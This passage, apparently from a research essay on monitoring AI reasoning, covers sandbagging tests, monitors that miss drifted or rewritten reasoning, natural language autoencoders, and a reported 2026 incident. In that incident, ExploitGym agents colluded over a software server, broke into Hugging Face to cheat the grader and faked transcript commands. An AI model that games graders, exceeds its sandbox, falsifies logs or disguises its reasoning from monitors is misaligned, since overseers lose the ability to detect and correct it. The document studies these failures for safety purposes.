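The sandbagging test uses an intervention. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without, then kept the problems on which the intervention appeared to make the model do worse. But even an intervention with no effect will appear to make the model do worse on nearly half of the problems by chance. A monitor that reads those answers is right to find no sandbagging, but the test counts this as a miss. Late in the run the model was hardly sandbagging any more, so these misses dominated the score.

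Since April 2026, the method has used 18 of each 30 answers to decide whether the effect on a problem is clear, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If the model fails 4 of 18 times without the intervention, it has to fail at least 10 of 18 times with it for the problem to count. Using the same answers to select problems and calculate the score would inflate the apparent effect, since a problem is more likely to be selected if its answers are extreme by chance.

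Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the problems counted towards the score from about step 600 onwards, and OpenAI treats the score there as too unreliable to report. The monitor's apparent failure disappeared. Anyone who tracks g-mean² over a training run to watch for drift could make the same mistake.

The April release also made public the code that calculates the score and most of the datasets. OpenAI added results to the system cards of older models back to o3, so outsiders can now compare model generations.

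### Changing the text on purpose

The tests above use reasoning as the model wrote it. Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether a monitor still copes.

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor to look for whatever its user describes. The monitor reads the task, the reasoning and the user's description, but not the final answer or the results of the model's actions. They tested it on 15,971 reasoning traces and eleven kinds of behaviour, from sabotage to leaking private data, and its average g-mean² was 0.70. They report that it still works when the reasoning is compressed or obfuscated.

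This is encouraging, and it is the closest thing here to a test of how a monitor handles a change of wording. But the words that remain in compressed text can all keep their usual meanings. A monitor might handle missing verbs and articles well and still misread an ordinary word, such as "scoreboard", that the model uses in a private sense.

In the same study, Yan and colleagues gave each monitor two descriptions of the behaviour, one specific and one general. These results may matter more for drift, because a company can write a specific description only of a danger it has already thought of. For sycophancy, the specific description was that a particular authority's opinion had moved the model towards answer B, and the general one was that the model had given in to outside pressure. Grok 4.6 scored 0.76 with the specific description and 0.35 with the general one. Averaged over all eleven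 behaviours, the best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, fell from 0.68 to 0.55, while OwlSight fell only from 0.70 to 0.67. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which was far better at spotting reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) with the general description.

Monitors built for one purpose did worst. QwenGuard, a model made to filter unsafe text, scored 0.81 on jailbreaks and exactly 0 on seven of the eleven behaviours. A score of 0 means it flagged either none of the real cases or all of the harmless ones. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that a safeguard can be tied to the examples it learned from, although here the behaviour changed rather than the language.

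Emmons and colleagues altered the language much more drastically, to test whether their automated legibility grader would detect the change. They took clear reasoning from correct answers and had it rewritten in a fictional language, or with a switch to another language every few words. They also replaced words with random ones that kept the grammar intact, and imitated the odd style of the o3 traces that OpenAI and Apollo Research had published. The original texts scored close to the maximum for legibility, while the altered ones scored between zero and half the maximum.

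So an automated reader can usually tell that text of this kind is strange, but it may still understand it. One of the alterations was Rot13, a simple cipher that turns "escape" into "rfpncr". A person can't read it at a glance, but a language model may well decode it. Emmons and colleagues deliberately grade whether a human could follow the text, and treat the result as an early warning and a lower limit on what an AI monitor could follow.

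Emmons and colleagues also graded real reasoning from five models on hard problems. Each model averaged above 97% of the maximum legibility score, and no trace scored below 2 out of 4. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2%, which is further reason to think the host, rather than the model, garbled the R1 traces that Jose collected. But they looked only at correct answers, and they warn that they don't know all the ways reasoning might become unreadable outside benchmarks.

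### What an average can hide

An invented example shows how a company could lose much of its monitoring without seeing its test score move. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct when the reasoning is readable and 30% when the language has drifted. It wrongly flags 10% of harmless work in either case. If a share d of the misconduct is in drifted reasoning, then

g-mean² = [0.9 · (1 − d) + 0.3 · d] × 0.9.

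The monitor's score is 0.78 when 5% of the misconduct is in drifted reasoning, 0.54 when half of it is, and 0.27 when all of it is. If the company tests the monitor only on readable traces from last year, the score stays at 0.81 however much of the misconduct is in drifted reasoning, because the test traces don't change.

OpenAI's suite partly avoids this problem because it runs the current model on the tasks, so the monitor would read any drifted language the model produced there. But drift can occur only on other tasks. Claude Mythos 5 lost its readable style mainly late in very long attempts at a card puzzle, and a suite without long puzzles would have missed that.

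Even at 5%, the average still looks good because 0.78 is close to 0.81, although the monitor misses most of the misconduct in the drifted part. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found a real case of this pattern using Terminal Wrench, a dataset that includes many reward hacks. The agent's actions alone reveal about 77% of these hacks. A monitor that sees only actions misses the other 23%, so detecting them requires evidence from the reasoning.

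Shiromani and Richter then rewrote the reasoning to sound like honest engineering and left every command and output unchanged. If an agent had written that it would overwrite a test to make it pass, the new text might describe the edit as updating an outdated file. On the 23% of hacks where the reasoning mattered, a monitor's catch rate fell from about 95% to between 4% and 11%. Across all hacks, it fell by only about 25 percentage points. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for the cases that depend on reasoning.

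The rewritten text was in plain English, so this tested misleading reasoning, not language drift. Drifted reasoning might do less damage, since it would leave the monitor without an explanation instead of giving it a false one. A monitor that ignored the reasoning could still catch the 77% of hacks that are visible in the actions. The lesson about averages applies to both misleading and drifted reasoning.

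Shiromani and Richter got more encouraging results when they told live agents to hack 27 tasks. A monitor calibrated on each model's own honest work caught nearly all the hacks. The same rewriting had a much weaker effect on this monitor, which still caught all 111 hacks that were visible in the actions and 13 of the 16 that weren't clearly visible. This calibration might also help with language drift, because it would show the monitor how the model writes when it is working honestly, but it would have to be repeated whenever the model's way of writing changed.

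### Treating unreadable text as an alarm

In the invented example, the monitor finds nothing wrong in the drifted reasoning and clears it, with no sign that it has failed. A company could instead flag any reasoning that the monitor, or a separate legibility check, can't follow. This would catch all the misconduct in drifted reasoning, but it would also flag all the harmless work written the same way. The effect on the score depends on how much of that harmless work there is.

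| Misconduct in drifted reasoning | Harmless work in drifted reasoning | Score if the monitor reads on as usual | Score if it flags all drifted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.27 | 0 |

The alarm helps a lot when drifted language is common in misconduct and rare in harmless work. If half of the misconduct contains drifted reasoning, the alarm improves the score as long as less than about 37% of the harmless work contains it too. If all of a model's reasoning has drifted, the alarm goes off every time, so it is useless for telling misconduct from harmless work.

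Even in the favourable case, catching more misconduct means reviewing many more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day and misbehave in 100 of them. With the figures in the second row, the alarm catches 35 more cases of misconduct and raises about 4,500 more false alarms, or nearly 130 for each extra catch. If each false alarm takes five minutes to read, staff would need about 375 more hours a day.

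A company could reduce this by judging each kind of task separately. Incomprehensible reasoning would be unusual and worth investigating when a model is answering a customer's email. In Mythos 5's card puzzle, it was normal by the end of training and was not evidence for or against misconduct.

A machine could also investigate the flagged text before a person does. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they finished, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", with their earlier reasoning still in view. This generally made them easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the question prompted. The answers alone helped less, which suggests that the models weren't very forthcoming with the user. This method is weaker for drifted text, because the new reasoning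 could be in the same private language. And when people asked GPT-5 what it meant by "marinade", it gave several different explanations.

All of this assumes that the text looks strange, but words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" appeared in ordinary sentences. A legibility check would rate such sentences as fully legible, and the monitor would keep failing without any warning.

### The Hugging Face break-in

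In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no monitor stopped them, though their language wasn't the reason. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a server meant for installing software, and that about 700 joined the attack. They mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

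OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concluded that the company's monitoring had been inadequate.

The models' written reasoning would have helped to catch the problem. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated grader. When one agent came across the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought at the time, but mainly for its staff's use of coding agents rather than for research runs like this one. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more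 than a day before the breach.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the physicist Barak Shoshany cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry replies that nobody had tried monitoring the reasoning in these runs, so the incident can't show that such monitoring fails.

Henry is right about that, but OpenAI's claim is weaker evidence than a proper test. OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied in detail, and gave no false-alarm rate for the new system. The claim therefore supports a high true positive rate in one case, but provides no evidence about the true negative rate, the other factor in g-mean².

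An alarm is also of little use if nobody acts on it. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity from ExploitGym agents. Staff investigated, found the agents using the software server as a message board, and decided the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they took the server offline, but the evaluations resumed two days later. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company can follow such a rule only if severe alerts are rare, because its research would keep stopping if every unreadable passage triggered one.

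The agents' language had changed slightly. They called themselves "poisoned" after illegitimately seeing a test's secret answer, and they called the scorer "causal" because they thought it checked how they had got the answer. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. When METR paraphrased the reasoning, it marked the parts it was unsure of. But the investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done and why, using about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files as context. The new terms, like the strange words in earlier models, were mostly labels for familiar things.

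The incident is also a reason not to rely on actions alone. Some agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale fakes of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. If an agent did fake such a log, its reasoning might be the only place it described the real command.

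### Whether any test reaches new concepts

None of these tests directly measures whether a monitor fails when a model's concepts change, and some would have trouble detecting such a failure. In a process evaluation, experts list the possible solutions in advance, so the list would not include a solution based on an idea nobody had thought of. Yan and colleagues labelled some behaviours, such as sabotage, by examining the model's reasoning. If the reasoning used concepts the labeller couldn't follow, the label could be wrong, and a monitor that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

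In discussing faithfulness, Guan and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete as long as the model and its monitor share the missing knowledge. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor can still follow the reasoning if it can also compute the product. A model with a new concept might skip a step that had become just as easy for it, and a monitor without that concept would have no way to fill the gap.

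Intervention tests are the most promising basis for a direct test because they show what influenced the model by comparing its behaviour with and without a change, which doesn't require understanding its reasoning. If adding a hint changes the model's answers from A to B, the hint influenced them regardless of which concepts the model used. Outcome tests share this advantage when a program can check the output. But both kinds of test are limited to what people can check, and beyond that limit Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator begin to give different answers.

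Researchers could still imitate conceptual drift by taking a concept away from the monitor instead of giving the model a new one. They could remove everything about electricity from a small monitor's training text, then have it watch a model that plans around lightning. An intervention test would show how much influence the monitor missed compared with one trained on the full text. The researchers could then add explanations or labelled examples and count how many the monitor needed to catch up. This would test the step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from a change in concepts to a monitor that fails to raise an alarm. However, it would make teaching the monitor the missing concept look easier than it might be with a real AI, because the researchers already understand electricity and could write the explanations themselves.

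## Whether machine concepts can be translated into human ones

In the experiment just described, researchers take away a concept they already understand. Helping a monitor is harder when a machine has formed a useful concept that no person has formed yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI's concepts being both different from human ones and hard to translate. The best-documented evidence on both points comes from chess.

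### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

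They represent a concept as a vector v in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others that its search had rated clearly worse. If the preferred moves follow a plan, some quantity should be higher along them. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ‖v‖₁, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

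where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred moves and z⁻ for those along the rejected ones. For example, if the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred case and (2, 1, 1) in the other, v = (0, 1, 0) picks out the only number that differs. Nobody has to name the concept beforehand.

Many vectors found this way are useless or stand for familiar ideas, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved more with this training than with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

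To test for novelty, the researchers ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Because the test uses only games as evidence of what grandmasters know, an idea they understand but seldom play could pass it.

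Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined puzzle score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out.

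One puzzle illustrates the difference in concepts. The grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but is lost if it is not. The pieces traded are the same in both cases, so their value alone does not reveal the difference.

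Players already knew every element of this plan, including provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. They were surprised by the combination and by the kind of position in which AlphaZero used it. The plan therefore differed less from human chess than a wholly new concept would. Yet Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters seem to have partly learned from examples something that nobody could state in a sentence. This resembles Kuhn's account of learning a second language without translating it.

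The result is mixed for monitoring. The concepts were learnable, but the students were among the best players alive, and they still missed about half of the new puzzles after their teacher had given them the right answers to earlier ones.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for a machine's concepts when existing words oversimplify them. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they worry that familiar labels hide this. Researchers who find a part of a network that responds to the sentiment of a text and call it the "sentiment neuron" are likely to think it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

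Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that long descriptions of machine concepts in ordinary words would be too cumbersome for people to use and combine, as if they had to describe a house each time they mentioned one. This is less of a problem for an automated monitor, which can read a page of description for every concept, though the description still has to be accurate.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can supply the description. They added a new word to a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and changed nothing else. A model receives each word as a vector, so they adjusted the new word's vector until requests for "a {new word} answer" produced the kind of answer shown in 2,100 training examples. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

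Plug-in evaluation tests the model's description of a new word by putting the description in place of the word and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words moved behaviour 92% of the way from normal to the target on average. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the small model's replies, moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms moved it 39%. For a word that made the model say "like" very often, however, the description moved behaviour only 32% of the way.

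Gemma suggested an unexpected synonym, "lack", for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer length of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to another word but that has the same effect on models.

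The evidence that people don't share this meaning is mostly the researchers' surprise. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be brief. Gemma and Gemini come from the same company, so the shared meaning may not extend to other models. Some of the other odd synonyms may be artifacts of the method. For example, the vector for the "like" word started as the vector for "single", and the model then produced the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect.

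Even so, "lack" illustrates a problem for translation into English. A monitor that is itself a language model might understand such a word better than a person would. But if it used the word in its report, a human reader could misunderstand it, just as a monitor might misread "scoreboard".

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2021, gives a reason to think that translation will usually be possible. According to the hypothesis, most details of a system don't affect distant things, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects on them. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but to predict how hard it pushes on a piston, you need only a few quantities such as temperature and volume. Any mind that has to make such predictions would benefit from learning these quantities.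 If most human concepts are summaries of this kind, an AI should learn them too.

AlphaZero also provides some support for this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the system had never seen a human game and its training did not reward human-like play.

But people may not have discovered a natural concept yet, like electric charge in the lightning example. The hypothesis then predicts that a capable AI will learn the concept and that people could benefit from learning it, but not that they already have a word for it.

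In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related claim that researchers can measure, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis holds that images and text are different projections of one underlying reality, and that models converge on a shared representation of that reality as they get larger and better. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

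The main evidence comes from comparing which items different models represent as similar. Suppose researchers give a thousand photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For a photograph of a harbour, they list the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly. They do the same with the caption and the language model. If three items appear in both lists, the overlap is 0.3. Averaged over all the items, this overlap tends to be higher for more capable models. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

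The most influential recent criticism is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues. Large models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the larger models' best match will tend to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure how high unrelated representations would score, then corrected for this. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in scores with model size then largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, but remained for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours. So larger models increasingly agree on which items are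 close together, but not on how close they are.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to a best match over layers can itself remove the trend. They consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that the original evidence came from neighbour overlap, which is a weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

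*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the similarity between them was concentrated in the processing of input, before the model settles on an answer. It was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. But if the pattern is right, models are most alike in how they represent their input and less alike in how they represent what to do next, which is the information a monitor needs.

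*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that models converge, but that researchers disagree about what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says the models may share spurious correlations rather than a picture of reality.

Models' concepts could converge with one another while moving away from people's. Two chess engines, for example, might agree closely about positions that grandmasters misjudge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect machines with superhuman abilities to widen the gap with people for this reason. Convergence between models would still help with monitoring, because a company could use a model it trusts to read the activations or reasoning of one it doesn't. The trusted model would need to be capable enough to have the same concepts.

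### What a probe learns

A probe avoids the need for a full translation by looking for one concept at a time. Researchers collect activations from examples that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. In its simplest form, the probe then learns a weight for each number in the activation:

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Training finds the direction w that best separates the labelled examples.

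Like the lightning alarm, a probe may miss the same danger when the model represents it differently. Suppose a coach wants a warning whenever a chess program is about to lose, and trains a probe on positions from human games. In most of those positions, the losing player has lost pieces, so the probe may mainly learn to detect lost pieces. It could then give the same output for AlphaZero's queen sacrifice with and without the pawn on h6, though White is winning in one case and losing in the other. The coach could label more positions by playing them out, but labeling is much harder when the probe has to detect a plan that people can't follow.

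In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) measured how well human concepts can be detected at different depths of a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive the model's stronger play. Guessing would be 50% accurate for a concept present in half of the positions.

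Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. That would fit the argument about monitors well, because the human concepts become harder to detect as the model gets closer to choosing a move. But the deeper layers might instead have discarded information that earlier layers had already used, or stored it in a form that the detection method couldn't read. Low accuracy shows that a monitor reading those layers would do badly, but not that a new concept has replaced the old one.

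### Models that describe activations in English

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to describe whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two further copies of the model under study:

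1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reproduction is close to the original, and trains the reconstructor to make it closer.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. This is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 100 and the reconstruction gives 30, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

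This reward doesn't depend on whether the description is readable, so the translator has the same problem as a model trained with RLVR. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and they penalise the verbaliser for moving away from that style. When they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They think much longer training would probably still produce a code that people couldn't read.

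The verbaliser was first trained on summaries in ordinary English, so it may describe an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one. Whatever is new about the concept could be in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions don't capture, though much of that variance may be unimportant detail.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and changed related words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with a word that fitted the mouse version.

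In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer.

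### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions often contain invented details. One quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. False claims about the text were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby words. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no original to check claims about the model's reasoning against.

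Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. If a verbaliser always wrote "harbour" for activations about airports, and the reconstructor learned this convention, the reconstructions could be perfect. Paraphrasing "harbour" as "port" wouldn't expose the mistake, because the reconstructor would treat both words the same way. Training on accurate summaries makes this unlikely for airports, but no accurate summaries exist when a concept is new. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator passed its tests for a similar reason.

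Šekrst and Geld accept that the editing experiments show a causal link between the activations and the model's choices, but they think the label is still uncertain. The edited state in the odd-number test might be a belief about reward or just a representation of the instructions, and the edit would have the same effect either way. They raise the same doubt about one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference shows that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use, but it might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

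*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports measurements that bear on this objection, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tasks with known answers, such as identifying the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. So the descriptions revealed knowledge the model had but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not have needed the descriptions.

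All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved in the first 100 steps of training. After that, the scores for identifying a book's historical period and for describing mathematical reasoning fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld, since better reconstruction came with less useful descriptions. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

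In one task, close to what a monitor has to do, the researchers showed the model a misleading mark beside a wrong answer and used the descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method clearly helped. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

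Another approach, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is to train models that take in activations and answer questions about them. A monitor can then ask directly about sabotage rather than rely on a description to mention it. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models, rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%, and the models could use the question itself to make up a plausible answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may therefore answer "no" because it cannot put into words a concept that is present in the activation.

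### Reading reasoning that a model didn't write

These tools could be most useful when a model reasons without writing anything. A paragraph describing one of Coconut's vectors could in principle mention all the paths that the vector represented, which a single decoded word couldn't do.

So far, tests with NLAs have mostly used ordinary models that do a little reasoning before they write. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed this.

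Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately with just a number, and decoded the activation at the last token before the answer into a description. Another model then judged whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, which relates the coefficients of an equation to its solutions. This is a weak test of decoding, because a description would get credit for mentioning a technique that suits the problem even if Qwen3-8B had found the answer another way.

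A better test is to change the hidden step and see whether the answer changes as expected. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. A decoder for latent reasoning would be much more convincing if changing each step it reported had the predicted effect on later steps.

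NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they write hundreds of tokens for every activation. If a model with recurrent depth ran 32 loops for each of 1,000 tokens, and an NLA wrote 300 tokens about each loop, the total would be 9.6 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over many positions. This helped reveal invented facts that lasted for a whole passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

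### What a monitor would need from a translation

Before relying on a translation, a company needs to know how often the tool misses something. The best figures come from a game in which Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and had an AI auditor look for it. Without access to the model's training data, auditors with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Despite this clear improvement, a failed search provides little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. If an audit finds 15% of such motives and never raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 8.6%.

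The tool would also have to work on a concept missing from its training. The game partly tests this, because the NLA's training texts never mentioned the fictional study behind the hidden motive. But the NLA started as a copy of the model that had learned about the study, and the motive was easy to state in English.

Chess could provide a harder test. Researchers could have a tool describe one of AlphaZero's concepts, give the description to a player or a weaker program, and measure how much it improves the reader's predictions of AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This would combine Hewitt and colleagues' plug-in evaluation with Schut and colleagues' teachability test. For the queen sacrifice, a good description would let the reader work out that the plan succeeds only with the pawn on h6. A description such as "White makes a bold sacrifice" would fail the test because, although it sounds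 right, it wouldn't help the reader tell when the sacrifice works.

The translation would need to be accurate even when a fluent guess would be wrong. Researchers can test this by planting a fact that the visible text contradicts, or by altering an activation and checking whether the description changes to match. The tool should also indicate when it can't describe something. A poor reconstruction of the activation might serve as a warning, provided this rarely happens when the model is doing harmless work. The company would have to repeat these tests on every new version of the model.

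A monitor wouldn't have to understand everything about a model's concepts. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) calls for a "translation layer" between human and AI science, and notes that millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors can rely on it because they have decades of results from patients. Developers could similarly rely on a translation they only partly understood if they could check it against enough cases in which they later learned what the model had been doing. They can already collect such cases for ordinary cheating on tests, but for escape attempts they would have to rely on staged examples, which the model might represent as tests rather than real attempts.
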